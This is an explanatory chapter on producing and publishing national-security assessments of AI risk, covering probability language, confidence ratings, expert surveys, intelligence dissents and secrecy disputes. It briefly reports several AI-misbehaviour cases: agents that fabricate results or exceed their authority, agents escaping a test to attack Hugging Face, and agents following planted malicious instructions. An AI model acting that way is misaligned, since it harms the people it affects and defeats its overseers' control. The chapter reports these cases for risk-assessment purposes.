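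Jackson and colleagues report that most current models of AI risk assume that such events are independent. They say this is rarely justified, because a system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. Correlation can also lower the result. If criminals start using a new model in ways that are easy to notice, hospitals may strengthen their defences before a big attack. Estimating the correlation between every pair of events soon becomes impractical, since five events form ten pairs and ten form forty-five. Comparing a few alternative futures, like the two in the table, is often enough to show whether correlation matters.

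The assessor also has to estimate the impact. If the attack would probably cause between 10 and 60 deaths, with 25 as the central guess, the average loss is 9% of 25, or about two deaths a year. That figure can help officials compare budgets, but it describes the threat poorly because no one expects an outcome of two deaths. Officials should see the probability and the range of harm side by side.

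### Words for probabilities

An assessor who arrives at 9% still has to express it in words, and officials interpret words such as "unlikely" very differently. Intelligence agencies therefore tie a few terms to fixed probability ranges. The American terms are in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) has since amended slightly. In Britain, Defence Intelligence developed a common scale in the early 2000s, according to the UK government. The current version, the PHIA Probability Yardstick, is in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

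| US terms | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
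| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |

An American analyst who gives an attack a 42% chance would call it "unlikely", while a British analyst would call the same estimate a "realistic possibility". An international assessment of AI that used either term without its percentage range would mislead readers in the other country. Other organisations' scales also differ, with "likely" beginning at 60% on a NATO scale and at 66% on the IPCC's.

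The British ranges have gaps between them, so the 7.5% from the invented example doesn't fit any term. The American ranges meet at their edges, and 4.5% and 9% fall on opposite sides of a boundary, so correcting for correlation would change the official description of the hospital attack from "remote" to "very unlikely". Few readers would infer from the new phrase that the estimate had doubled.

The UK government prefers words to numbers because most intelligence judgements don't come from quantitative data, and a figure like 55% could look too exact. That is a fair concern, but in experiments, people given an official scale still often interpreted its terms outside the stated ranges. Printing the range beside the word prevents much of this misreading without implying false precision.

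Having a standard doesn't ensure that analysts use it. An experienced intelligence editor argued in The Cipher Brief that the American bands require distinctions of five percentage points, which nobody can make about human behaviour. The editor recalled that only a tiny share of the thousands of assessments they had written or edited used the official framework. This is one person's account, but a sponsor who wants standard terms should probably make them a condition of accepting the report.

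Under the American directive, analysts should also identify plausible alternative explanations, name signs that would change their minds, and explain how a new judgement differs from the last one. They should tell readers about significant differences in judgement between agencies. They should not avoid difficult judgements to reduce the risk of being wrong, and should state the likelihood, timing and nature of what they expect. This last rule is particularly relevant to AI, where it is tempting to say only that the future is uncertain. The AI passage in the 2026 *Annual Threat Assessment* contains no likelihoods and falls well short of the rule.

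### What confidence adds

A probability doesn't show how good the evidence behind it is. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and someone who has just found a bent one may both say that heads has a 50% chance. The first person won't change that figure after ten more tosses, but the second might. Intelligence agencies use "high", "moderate" and "low" confidence to express this difference.

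British analysts base the confidence rating on their information, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex or fast-changing the subject is. They also state what remains uncertain and, where appropriate, what would increase their confidence. ODNI forbids American analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

Separating the sentences hasn't solved the problem. In a paper completed in 2019 and released in 2024, the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff, found that agencies still disagreed about what the confidence levels meant and seemed to choose "moderate" for most products. It also pointed out that confidence and likelihood are not fully independent, because an analyst with poor evidence can't reasonably claim that an invasion is almost certain.

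An AI assessor can avoid most of this by saying what could move the estimate and by how much. A finding on the invented hospital scenario might read:

"It is very unlikely (about 9%) that criminals will use an AI agent to cripple a large hospital group for more than a week in the next year. We have low confidence in this estimate because it relies on tests against undefended networks. A test with active defenders could halve or double the estimate."

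The label "low" does little work here. The last sentence gives an official a reason to pay for the test.

Before publishing, the assessor should ask outsiders to make their own estimates for the events in the draft without seeing its numbers, because people who see an estimate first tend to stay close to it. If the two sets of estimates differ, the assessor can identify which event accounts for the difference and ask whether the groups had different evidence or interpreted it differently. The report should record any difference that remains after this discussion.

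### How 64 experts scored five threats in Australia

A 2025 Australian survey tried to rate AI threats on the same scale as other dangers a government plans for. The charity Good Ancestors asked 64 experts to assess five threats using a method adapted from Britain's national risk assessment. The experts came from universities, law firms and AI laboratories, according to Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025).

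The experts first estimated how likely each threat was to cause at least "moderate" harm (at least nine deaths or A$20 million in economic cost) in Australia within five years. They then estimated how severe the harm would be if it happened, using bands that rose from "moderate" through "significant" (41 to 200 deaths) and "severe" (201 to 1,000) to "catastrophic" (more than 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion). Finally, they judged whether existing government measures were adequate. The table gives the share of experts who chose each answer, as reported in Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to the Australian government.

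| Threat | At least moderate harm is likely (55% or more) | Harm would be significant or worse | Harm would be catastrophic | Current measures are inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents make mistakes or fabricate results | 71% | 48% | Not given | 78% |
| Agents exceed their authority | 47% | 43% | 9% | 80% |
| People misuse open-weight models | 52% | 67% | 17% | 86% |
| Models give people access to dangerous capabilities | 33% | 77% | 42% | 84% |
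| Developers lose control of a model | 18% | 74% | 54% | 93% |

The experts thought the most probable threats would do less damage than the less probable ones. They expected incompetent agents to cause trouble soon, and considered loss of control the least likely threat but potentially the worst. They ranked access to dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or advanced hacking, as the top priority, though it would have come fourth in a ranking by likelihood alone.

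*AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (The Strategist, 2025), which presents the survey's results, gives loss of control a likelihood of 10–20% and compares it to a pandemic in likelihood and consequence. It also ranks all five AI threats above terrorist attacks on public transport. The survey does not fully support these comparisons. British officials describe a reasonable worst case for each risk and estimate the likelihood and impact of that case. The Australian experts estimated the likelihood of at least moderate harm and judged severity separately. The chance of a catastrophe must be lower than the chance of at least moderate harm, unless every loss of control would be catastrophic.

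Estimates may also cover different periods. Britain's 2023 public risk register used a two-year period for malicious attacks and a five-year period for accidents and natural hazards. A five-year estimate for AI would tend to look larger than a two-year estimate for terrorism because it covers more time.

The "moderate" threshold also covers very different events. An accounting agent that cost companies A$20 million without hurting anyone would count, and so would an attack that killed nine people. The 71% who thought harm from unreliable agents was likely may have been thinking mostly of financial losses. A government would have learned much more from separate questions about deaths and money.

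The experts' median answer, the middle one when answers are ranked by severity, was that loss of control would be catastrophic. This hides a disagreement, because about a quarter of the experts expected moderate harm at most. They may think operators would soon shut down a runaway system, or they may have imagined a less capable system. An official needs to know which, because the first belief depends on good monitoring and the second on forecasts of progress.

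The experts may also have been unrepresentative. Good Ancestors was campaigning for an Australian AI Act and a national safety institute, and people who agree with a campaign are more likely to spend time on its survey. The experts' near-agreement that current measures are inadequate is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The exercise still has value because the bands are explicit, the method is public, and other agencies could repeat it with a different group, preferably one that includes intelligence officers with access to secret evidence.

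A larger survey has since produced similarly worrying results. Researchers at the University of Queensland and MIT's FutureTech group questioned 272 experts, according to the university's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026). MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* ranks dangerous capabilities first for expected harm, and they also came first in the Australian list of priorities. The two surveys aren't fully independent, because a FutureTech researcher contributed to the Australian one.

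In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the experts surveyed gave each of 24 risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophic outcomes, even with practical safeguards in place. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 70% (1 − 0.95²⁴). The risks overlap heavily, so the combined chance is lower, but readers should still question the estimates. Either the experts were extremely worried or some of them used 5% to mean "small". A survey can check this by asking respondents directly for the chance of any catastrophe and showing them where their answers conflict.

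### Agency dissents in the 2002 estimate on Iraq

A survey can hide disagreements by averaging the answers, but US intelligence agencies have long printed theirs. When they write a joint National Intelligence Estimate, an agency that disagrees can add its own view, traditionally in a footnote. The October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction contained several dissents, some of which were right.

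Most agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and cited its attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research found no compelling case that Iraq had a comprehensive nuclear programme. The Energy Department, which employed the government's leading experts on uranium centrifuges, thought the tubes were probably meant for something else but agreed that Iraq was restarting the programme. Air Force intelligence disputed the claim that Iraq was developing drones mainly to deliver chemical and biological weapons. After the invasion, inspectors found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and never restarted it.

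The dissents didn't stop a bad judgement from dominating the estimate. The agencies had written the estimate in about three weeks for a Congress that was about to vote on war, and few legislators read beyond the summary. The State Department's bureau had called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious", but its comment appeared some 60 pages away from the passage it disputed, so an official who looked up the claim could easily have missed it.

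Footnotes also don't expose an error that every agency shares. Every agency wrongly accepted that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and the estimate stated this with high confidence. The agencies all assumed that Iraq was hiding weapons it had once possessed, and much of the case for mobile biological laboratories came from one defector, code-named Curveball, who had made up his story.

The National Intelligence University notes that the estimate also used confidence levels without explaining them. In 2004 Congress required regular reviews of whether analysts expressed uncertainty properly, and the first version of ICD 203 followed in 2007.

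An AI assessment could repeat the mistake of treating shared evidence as independent confirmation. If three agencies consider a model safe because they have all read the same test results from its developer, officials have only one piece of evidence. The assessment should therefore list the source behind each agency's view. It should also print any dissent in the summary and directly below the judgement it disputes, with the dissenting agency's own probability. An agency that puts a risk at 30% when the others say 40% disagrees only slightly, but one that says 2% probably interprets the evidence very differently.

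### Team B and the Soviet Union

In 1976 the director of the CIA, George H. W. Bush, let a panel of outsiders write a rival assessment of Soviet strategic aims, using the same secret evidence as the government's own analysts. The president's foreign intelligence advisory board had pressed for the exercise because some of its members believed the CIA was underestimating the Soviet threat. The historian Richard Pipes led the panel, which became known as Team B. Two other outside panels worked on missile accuracy and air defence.

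Team B found a real weakness in the official work. Its members argued that the CIA's analysts spent too much effort counting weapons and assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war much as Americans did. An analyst who assumes that a rival state's leaders think about AI much as Americans do may conclude that they would never release a dangerous model, because an American company wouldn't.

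But the organisers had deliberately picked people with a darker view of Soviet intentions than the CIA's, and did not set up a panel of people who thought the CIA was too alarmed. Team B expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had fewer than half that number. When the panel found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without using sound, it suggested that the system might already exist and have escaped notice. This reasoning can't be proved wrong, because both finding the system and not finding it would count in its favour.

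The exercise probably pushed policy in the wrong direction. That year's official estimate was harsher than its predecessors, and Team B's conclusions soon reached the newspapers. A 1989 CIA review found that estimates from 1974 to 1986 had repeatedly exaggerated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its strategic forces, so the official analysts had already been erring in the direction Team B wanted them to go.

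A rival panel is still worth having for a large AI assessment, particularly when the main authors all worry about the risks or all doubt them. The sponsor should recruit challengers from both sides and give every group the same evidence. It should set the questions in advance and ask for numerical answers that someone can later score for accuracy, for example with the Brier score. Without such questions, the panel with the best writers or press contacts may win the argument.

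### Line-by-line approval at the IPCC

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) involves governments in writing its reports. Scientists draft long chapters and a short summary for policymakers. Government delegates must then agree on every sentence of the summary, while the scientists check that each change still fits the chapters. Governments accept the chapters as a whole and don't edit them.

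This procedure makes it hard for ministers to dismiss the summary's findings, because their own country's delegates have approved them. The summary's authors also have to explain vague or badly written sentences to nearly 200 governments, many of which have scientists in their delegations.

Delegates can use the same power to remove findings that are true but inconvenient. In April 2014 governments met in Berlin to approve a summary on how to reduce emissions. They deleted material that grouped countries by income, because it could have affected negotiations over who should cut emissions most. Robert Stavins, an economist who helped write the chapter on international cooperation, complained that delegates had removed about three-quarters of the text on his subject. The deleted material stayed in the longer report, but most ministers read only the summary.

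Approving the summary doesn't catch errors elsewhere in the report. One of the long chapters in the IPCC's 2007 report claimed that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which was badly wrong. Reviewers had questioned the claim, but the authors didn't correct it, and the IPCC withdrew it only in 2010. Line-by-line approval focuses attention on the most politically important sentences, so catching factual mistakes in the chapters depends on ordinary expert review.

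The IPCC records disagreement through its confidence ratings. Authors base each rating on how much good evidence there is and how far experts agree about it, so a dispute lowers the stated confidence. But readers can't see who disagreed or what the minority would have written. They also can't tell whether "medium confidence" reflects a shortage of data or disagreement among experts, unless the authors add the separate ratings for evidence and agreement.

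Some participants in the workshop on AI risk liked the idea of an IPCC for AI, which could compare several independent risk models and explain where they agreed. These participants also noted, according to Jackson and colleagues, that consensus had exposed the IPCC to political pressure, and that its reports had tended to understate the pace of climate change compared with the upper range of projections. An AI version would probably face stronger pressure, because the United States and China have most of the leading developers and either government could object to a sentence that might justify restrictions on them. Approval also takes time, and the IPCC's main reports come out every five to seven years, which would be too slow for a technology whose leading models change within months.

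### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report was designed to involve governments without letting them control the text. More than 30 countries and several international organisations nominate members of an advisory panel, which comments on drafts. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the report, decides with the writers what to change. The United Nations has since created a separate scientific panel on AI with its own rules.

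Bengio told TIME that the United States had commented on drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to back the final version. The report, which involved more than 100 experts, still came out on 3 February. If the writers had needed every government's approval, American officials could have blocked it or forced them to weaken it. The drawback of not requiring approval is that a government can more easily ignore a finding it hasn't approved, and the United States is home to most of the leading AI companies.

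Speed is another advantage. The writers published two shorter updates in October and November 2025, between the first and second full editions, because new developments had made parts of the first out of date. They could hardly have done this if every line had needed approval.

The 2026 edition expresses uncertainty mainly in ordinary words. It reports that several developers added safeguards to new models after their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. It treats a slowdown, steady improvement and a sharp acceleration in AI progress as plausible by 2030. It says that current systems lack the abilities needed to cause a loss of control but are improving in relevant areas, and that experts disagree about how likely that outcome is. It also describes gaps in the evidence on each topic.

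This wording accurately reflects how little anyone knows, but it is hard to use. "Could not rule out" describes the limits of a test, so a health minister can't tell from it whether the writers think a model has a 1% or a 40% chance of giving a novice serious help, and those figures would justify very different spending. Reporting only that experts disagree also leaves out how many hold each view and what evidence would change their minds.

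The break-in at Hugging Face five months later exposed the same weakness. The report had given readers no probability, for use in planning, that agents would soon escape a test and attack another company. The incident doesn't contradict the February judgement, because the report defines loss of control as a situation with no clear way to regain control, and OpenAI contained its agents.

The writers could fix much of this without giving governments more power. For perhaps twenty important questions, each writer and panel member could privately estimate a probability, and the report could print the full spread of answers beside the text. A wide spread would show officials that the experts are divided, and those with the highest and lowest estimates could explain their reasoning in a short note. Some experts would object that such numbers are little better than guesses, and they should be free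 to decline. The report should say how many did.

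## Deciding what to publish and what to classify

Even a careful estimate helps only the people allowed to read it. An assessment usually contains a few dangerous details among much harmless material, so it makes sense to decide passage by passage who may read it. In 2026, US officials mostly made that decision for whole documents. They reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing any of its evaluations, and they withheld every page they had found on the rules for reviewing new models.

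### What secrecy protects

A published account of how a model broke into a hospital's network could help others do the same. The danger usually fades because the software's maker can fix the flaw, and security researchers commonly give makers about 90 days to do so before publishing. No similar fix exists for a pathogen recipe, so an assessor may have to keep a biological finding secret for decades.

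A conclusion alone can expose an intelligence source. If only four officials in a foreign ministry knew of a plan to steal model weights, publishing a sentence about the plan shows the ministry whom to investigate.

Developers give government testers confidential access to unreleased models, and US law makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authority. Where access is voluntary, a company whose plans leaked could also stop cooperating.

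Publishing a test helps people beat it. Developers can train models on the questions, and a foreign hacking group can see which intrusions testers look for and work on others.

Each of these arguments applies to only part of an assessment. They rarely apply to how many attempts a tester made, whether anyone was defending the network, or how confident the assessors are.

### What publication is good for

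Outsiders can catch mistakes only in work they can see. UK AISI published the conditions and results of its test of Claude Mythos Preview, so any reader could work out how uncertain the success rate was. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which the non-profit filed to obtain the government's rules for reviewing models, describes another example, the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report about six weeks after the attack. On the same day, the independent evaluators METR and Redwood Research published their own reconstruction from about 1,300 agent transcripts.

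Defenders need the findings too, and most of the people who protect hospitals and small utilities have no security clearance. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from China's DeepSeek. CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were about 12 times more likely than the American models it tested to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. A company choosing a model to read its incoming email could use this finding immediately.

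Publication also affects trust. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, an opinion piece, describes an evaluation as a second voice on the developer's safety claims. If the government doesn't publish the evaluation, people have to take both the developer and the government at their word. When officials restrict a model without publishing the evaluation, the public can't tell whether they found a danger or dislike the company.

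Finally, publishing a series of assessments makes political interference easier to notice. Because earlier editions of the *Annual Threat Assessment* were public, journalists could see that mentions of disinformation had almost disappeared from it. But publication can also invite interference, since an official who knows a finding will make headlines has more reason to soften the draft. Publication works best as a protection when someone outside the office also holds the original draft.

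### The halt to CAISI's reports

CAISI had published only a handful of its more than 40 evaluations. The latest to draw attention in Congress was an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, dated 1 May.

On 9 June, a week after President Trump signed EO 14409, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration implemented the order. CAISI could still test models and share results inside the government. The report, which the Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter, who also said that the White House had made CAISI take down its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

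The reported reason concerned timing and did not identify any finding that would do harm. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* mentions growing concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyber attacks or biological weapons. That concern would justify withholding some results, but hardly all of them. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston neither confirmed nor explained the instruction. She praised Cairncross and said that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda.

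The Journal's sources also described a dispute over who should control evaluations. Some officials were upset because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and some saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over evaluations. OpenAI had been urging officials to preserve CAISI's role. David Sacks, then an outside adviser, worried that overzealous testing by any agency would slow the release of models. Without a published instruction, outsiders can't tell how much of the decision was about security and how much was about control over evaluations.

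In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) called the halt censorship of a civilian body whose job is to work in public. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, objected more tactfully. In a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, he welcomed the NSA's part in testing and asked that CAISI publish "to the extent possible", arguing that its reports help other researchers and warn American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

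Budd chose an argument the administration would like, but it is strongest for foreign models. If a government centre published flaws in DeepSeek's models but not those in American ones, foreign readers would reasonably treat its reports as advertising for American models.

Publication had not resumed by 8 November, according to the Associated Press. The original reason for the pause had weakened by then, because the White House had, three months earlier, finished the review framework that the order called for. But the centre put its name to the voluntary incident practices in October. Officials have therefore let it advise developers in public, while its findings about their models stay private.

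Britain's findings reached the public another way, through the "system cards" that developers publish with new models to describe their abilities and risks. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none by CAISI. A reader can't tell whether CAISI missed those flaws, found others and didn't disclose them, or never had the chance to look. System cards are also a weak substitute for a government report because the developer decides what goes in them.

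### The dispute over EO 14409

The order classifies the benchmark, meaning the tests and threshold for covered frontier models, but not the voluntary framework for submitting one.

Hickok mainly objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* adds that the order requires no public criteria or outside attempts to break the models, and provides no way to challenge a designation. CBS News pointed out that neither the government nor a developer has to reveal that a review took place.

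The missing summary is the hardest of these omissions to defend, because officials could write one without publishing any test questions. The point about auditors is weaker, because the order leaves in place their general power to examine agencies, and a congressional committee could still ask them to use it. But intelligence agencies have often resisted such audits, so an explicit instruction would have avoided a long argument about access.

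The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and applies it. This is a little overstated, because the Treasury and CISA formally share in setting it. But on Budd's reading, the director also decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers, so outside experts who might spot a mistake see an assessment only if the director chooses to share it.

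The best argument for secrecy is that a public benchmark would reveal what the government can detect. Hickok, though a critic, accepts that classification stops adversaries from working this out. Semafor's opinion column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* makes the related argument that the review mainly gives officials a head start on new hacking abilities, which any government would want to keep to itself. It plays down the idea that the government is hiding a mature safety test.

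The two arguments justify secrecy for different lengths of time. A head start on one model mostly ends when the model goes on sale, since foreign agencies can then test it themselves. Knowledge of what the NSA can't detect stays useful until the NSA can detect it. The tests should therefore stay secret much longer than the results.

Outsiders could still judge the quality of a secret test if the NSA published old questions after replacing them, as exam boards do. Technical methods may also eventually help. In March 2026 CAISI began working with OpenMined, a non-profit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026).

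Neither argument gives much reason to withhold the framework. On 3 August an unnamed White House official acknowledged that it was unclassified, but said this didn't mean the administration would "broadcast" such things to everyone. The White House says it discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, so the companies with the most to gain from gaming the procedure already know about it.

Protect Democracy asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It said it wanted only the procedure, terms, participants and legal basis, not the classified benchmarks or thresholds. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

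Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reported that officials refused the request on 30 October, withholding all 60 pages of the 30 records they had found. One record was the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government claimed exemptions for it that cover classified information, information protected by other laws, and privileged internal discussions.

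The claim that the document is classified is hard to reconcile with what the official said in August. Both statements could be true if only part of the document is secret or if officials classified it later. But the government also said it couldn't separate out any part for release. It seems unlikely that every line about how a company requests a review would help a spy, though a judge who read the seven pages might agree with the government.

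### Senator Warner's remark

Secrecy also fails when a conclusion becomes public but the method behind it stays secret. On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, vice-chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a public hearing that Anthropic's Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command.

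None of the witnesses was likely to correct him. The Senate Banking Committee's hearing, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), was mainly about innovation and affordability. The four witnesses came from a trade association, two conservative think tanks and AI Now, a research institute critical of the industry.

The Economist then quoted the remark, and social media users turned it into "NSA confirms a breach", according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. The Russian news site Lenta.ru stated as fact in its headline that a neural network had hacked the NSA's secret data (*Нейросеть взломала засекреченные данные Агентства национальной безопасности США*, 2026). Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, said it had been a mistake to use the quotation without caveats. He thought the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools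 under very particular conditions. An editor at NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, told Straight Arrow that such corrections seldom reach as many people as the original claim.

A partial correction from the government came twelve days later, on 23 June. An unnamed official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run a test together, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The official said Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA declined to comment.

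The public was left with a senator's second-hand account and an anonymous official's version of it, which differ on whether the model got in. Even the correction omits most of what an assessor would ask:

- Did Mythos start from outside the networks, or with a user's account?
- How much did people and other software help?
- How many systems did the test cover, and was anyone defending them?
- Have the owners repaired the flaws?

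UK AISI had disclosed several such facts about its own test in April. The NSA could probably answer most of these questions without naming a system or describing a flaw.

The Commerce Department barred foreign users from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 the day after the hearing, though nothing in the public record suggests that Warner's remark led to the ban. More than 100 security specialists and executives objected that Anthropic's Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Anyone judging the dispute needed to know whether Mythos had broken in by itself or had produced a list of weaknesses that other models might also have found.

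### A release scheme

Assessors can prevent much of this trouble by planning three versions of the report from the start, instead of writing a secret one and asking afterwards what they can release.

| Version | Who reads it | What it contains | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified annex | Cleared officials, congressional intelligence committees, auditors | Test questions, attack steps, intelligence and its sources | Nothing that bears on the judgement |
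| Version for cleared companies | Cleared staff at developers and at companies that run critical systems | Flaws they can fix, warning signs, recommended defences | Intelligence sources, live test questions, other companies' secrets |
| Public summary | Everyone | Test conditions, main findings with probability ranges, confidence, dissents, evidence the developer refused to supply | Details that would help an attacker, expose a source or reveal a trade secret |

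A public summary can be short. For a test like the one Warner described, it might read as follows, with invented numbers:

"We tested the model on 12 government networks for five days each. It started with an ordinary employee's account and had no human help. It found serious flaws in nine networks and used them to take control of two. Nobody was defending the networks. We have moderate confidence that it would do as well on similar undefended networks, and low confidence that it would do so against active defenders. The owners have repaired the flaws."

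If an agency fears that publishing "nine of 12" would draw attention to its weakness, it could write "most" until the repairs are finished and then publish the number.

The public version of an assessment has to keep the doubts as well as the findings. In October 2002 the CIA published an unclassified paper on Iraq's weapons, based on a classified estimate. The Senate Intelligence Committee later found that the public paper had dropped many of the estimate's caveats and obscured disagreements between agencies. A reviewer who has security clearance and wrote neither version should therefore confirm in writing that the public version gives the same likelihoods and dissents as the classified one.

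Many hospitals and small utilities employ nobody with a clearance, so the agency should also prepare a cut-down form of the company version that their security managers can receive under a confidentiality agreement. Every eligible company should get its copy on the same day, because early warning of a flaw is worth money. Protect Democracy complains that rivals and customers don't know what the government's "trusted partners" know.

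A review deadline and automatic release of unclassified text protect a contractor's right to publish, and both should apply here too. Thirty days from delivery is probably enough for most assessments. The summary of a pre-release test should come out no later than the model. Each withheld passage should also have a set date for being reviewed again, soon after the repair if it concerns a software flaw and perhaps years later if it concerns an intelligence source. The halt at CAISI had no published end date, which made it easy to prolong.

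One named official should have to justify whatever stays secret. That official should be senior enough to overrule the agency that wants material withheld, and should not run the programme under assessment. The list of withheld records that Protect Democracy received is a usable model. It describes each document without revealing its contents and gives the legal ground for withholding it, but it took twelve weeks and a lawsuit to obtain. The official should publish a similar list with every summary, and send fuller, signed reasons to the intelligence committees and the agency's inspector general. President Obama's 2009 order on classified information barred officials from classifying anything to hide an error or avoid embarrassment, and the inspector general could check the signed reasons against that rule.

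## Getting the assessment used in policy

An assessment has influenced policy if a decision, law or budget would have been different without it. A sponsor can't measure this by counting citations or friendly meetings, because officials can read a sound assessment and change nothing, or praise one because it supports something they had already decided to do.

### Telling influence from coincidence

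An investigator can start by comparing the recommendation with the text that officials adopted. Unusual details are much better evidence of influence than a shared subject, because many groups may have asked for the same thing. If a commission proposed a committee with three particular officials as joint heads, and the law names the same three, somebody probably copied the proposal. Differences matter too. If the legislature changed "shall" to "may", it made a required action optional.

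Dates can rule out a report's influence on a policy. President Biden, for example, signed his AI order before Gladstone AI delivered its report. But legislators often settle a provision months before a bill passes, so the investigator should check when the provision first appeared in a draft as well as when the bill was signed.

Drafts, emails and testimony can then show how the idea got from the report into policy. Authors and their allies like to take credit, so the most convincing witness is usually an official who opposed the change and admits that they lost because of the report. Documents may still leave doubt, as they do about RAND's role in Biden's order.

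The hardest step is to ask what would have happened anyway. Nobody can observe that, but an investigator can find out whether officials were considering the change before the report arrived, and who else was campaigning for it. The quantity to estimate is:

influence = chance of the decision with the assessment − chance of the decision without it

This formula shows why counting adopted recommendations is misleading. In an example with invented percentages, two commissions each make ten recommendations. One asks for things agencies already want to do, and the other asks for changes that powerful people oppose.

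| Commission | Chance of adoption with its report | Chance without its report | Expected adoptions out of ten | Adoptions the report caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy requests | 90% | 85% | 9 | 0.5 |
| Hard requests | 15% | 2% | 1.5 | 1.3 |

On a simple count, the first commission looks six times as successful. The second changed more than twice as much.

The scorecard for the Cyberspace Solarium Commission has this problem. Congress created the commission to propose a strategy for defending the country against cyber attacks, and it made 82 recommendations in March 2020. Its successor body, CSC 2.0, tracks their implementation. The *2024 Annual Report on Implementation* (2024) put only seven of the 82 in its two lowest categories, "progress limited" and "significant barriers". The law firm Covington (2024) noted that many of those seven probably need legislation, such as a law to protect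 companies from lawsuits when they follow federal orders during an attack. The easier recommendations had moved ahead, and the categories don't show which of them agencies would have carried out without the commission.

### Tama's study of 51 commissions

People in Washington often joke that problems are sent to commissions to be forgotten. Political scientist Jordan Tama's *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011) tested this belief on all 51 US national security commissions that reported from 1981 through 2006. Tama counted only temporary advisory panels with at least one member from outside government.

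He measured influence in two ways, which Holsti, Dahl and colleagues discuss in detail in *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (2012). He checked whether the government adopted a commission's main recommendations, at least in part, within two years. He also asked more than 200 commission participants and officials to rate a commission's effect on policy from one (none) to five (very large). The median commission scored 2.95. The 9/11 Commission scored highest, at 4.61, and a 1992 commission on women in the armed forces scored lowest, at 1.33.

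| Condition | What Tama found | His explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis | Commissions created after a disaster or scandal had more influence than those created in quiet times | The event makes existing policy unpopular, so politicians need a proposal they can agree on |
| Appointing authority | Commissions created by the executive branch had more influence than those created by Congress | The executive appoints members faster, and they are less divided by party |
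| Mandate | Narrow mandates led to more reform than broad ones | Members agree more easily and can campaign for fewer things |
| Unanimity | More than two-thirds of commissions issued unanimous reports, and Tama considers agreement important to their influence | Support from both parties suggests that a proposal is politically safe |

The case for unanimity rests more on interviews and case studies than on statistics, because the book's statistical chapter, *The Impact of National Security Commissions* (Tama, 2011), was designed to test the other three conditions and a rival theory that expertise matters most. The 9/11 Commission is an exception to the pattern, since Congress created it and gave it a broad mandate. It compensated with a united report and a long public campaign.

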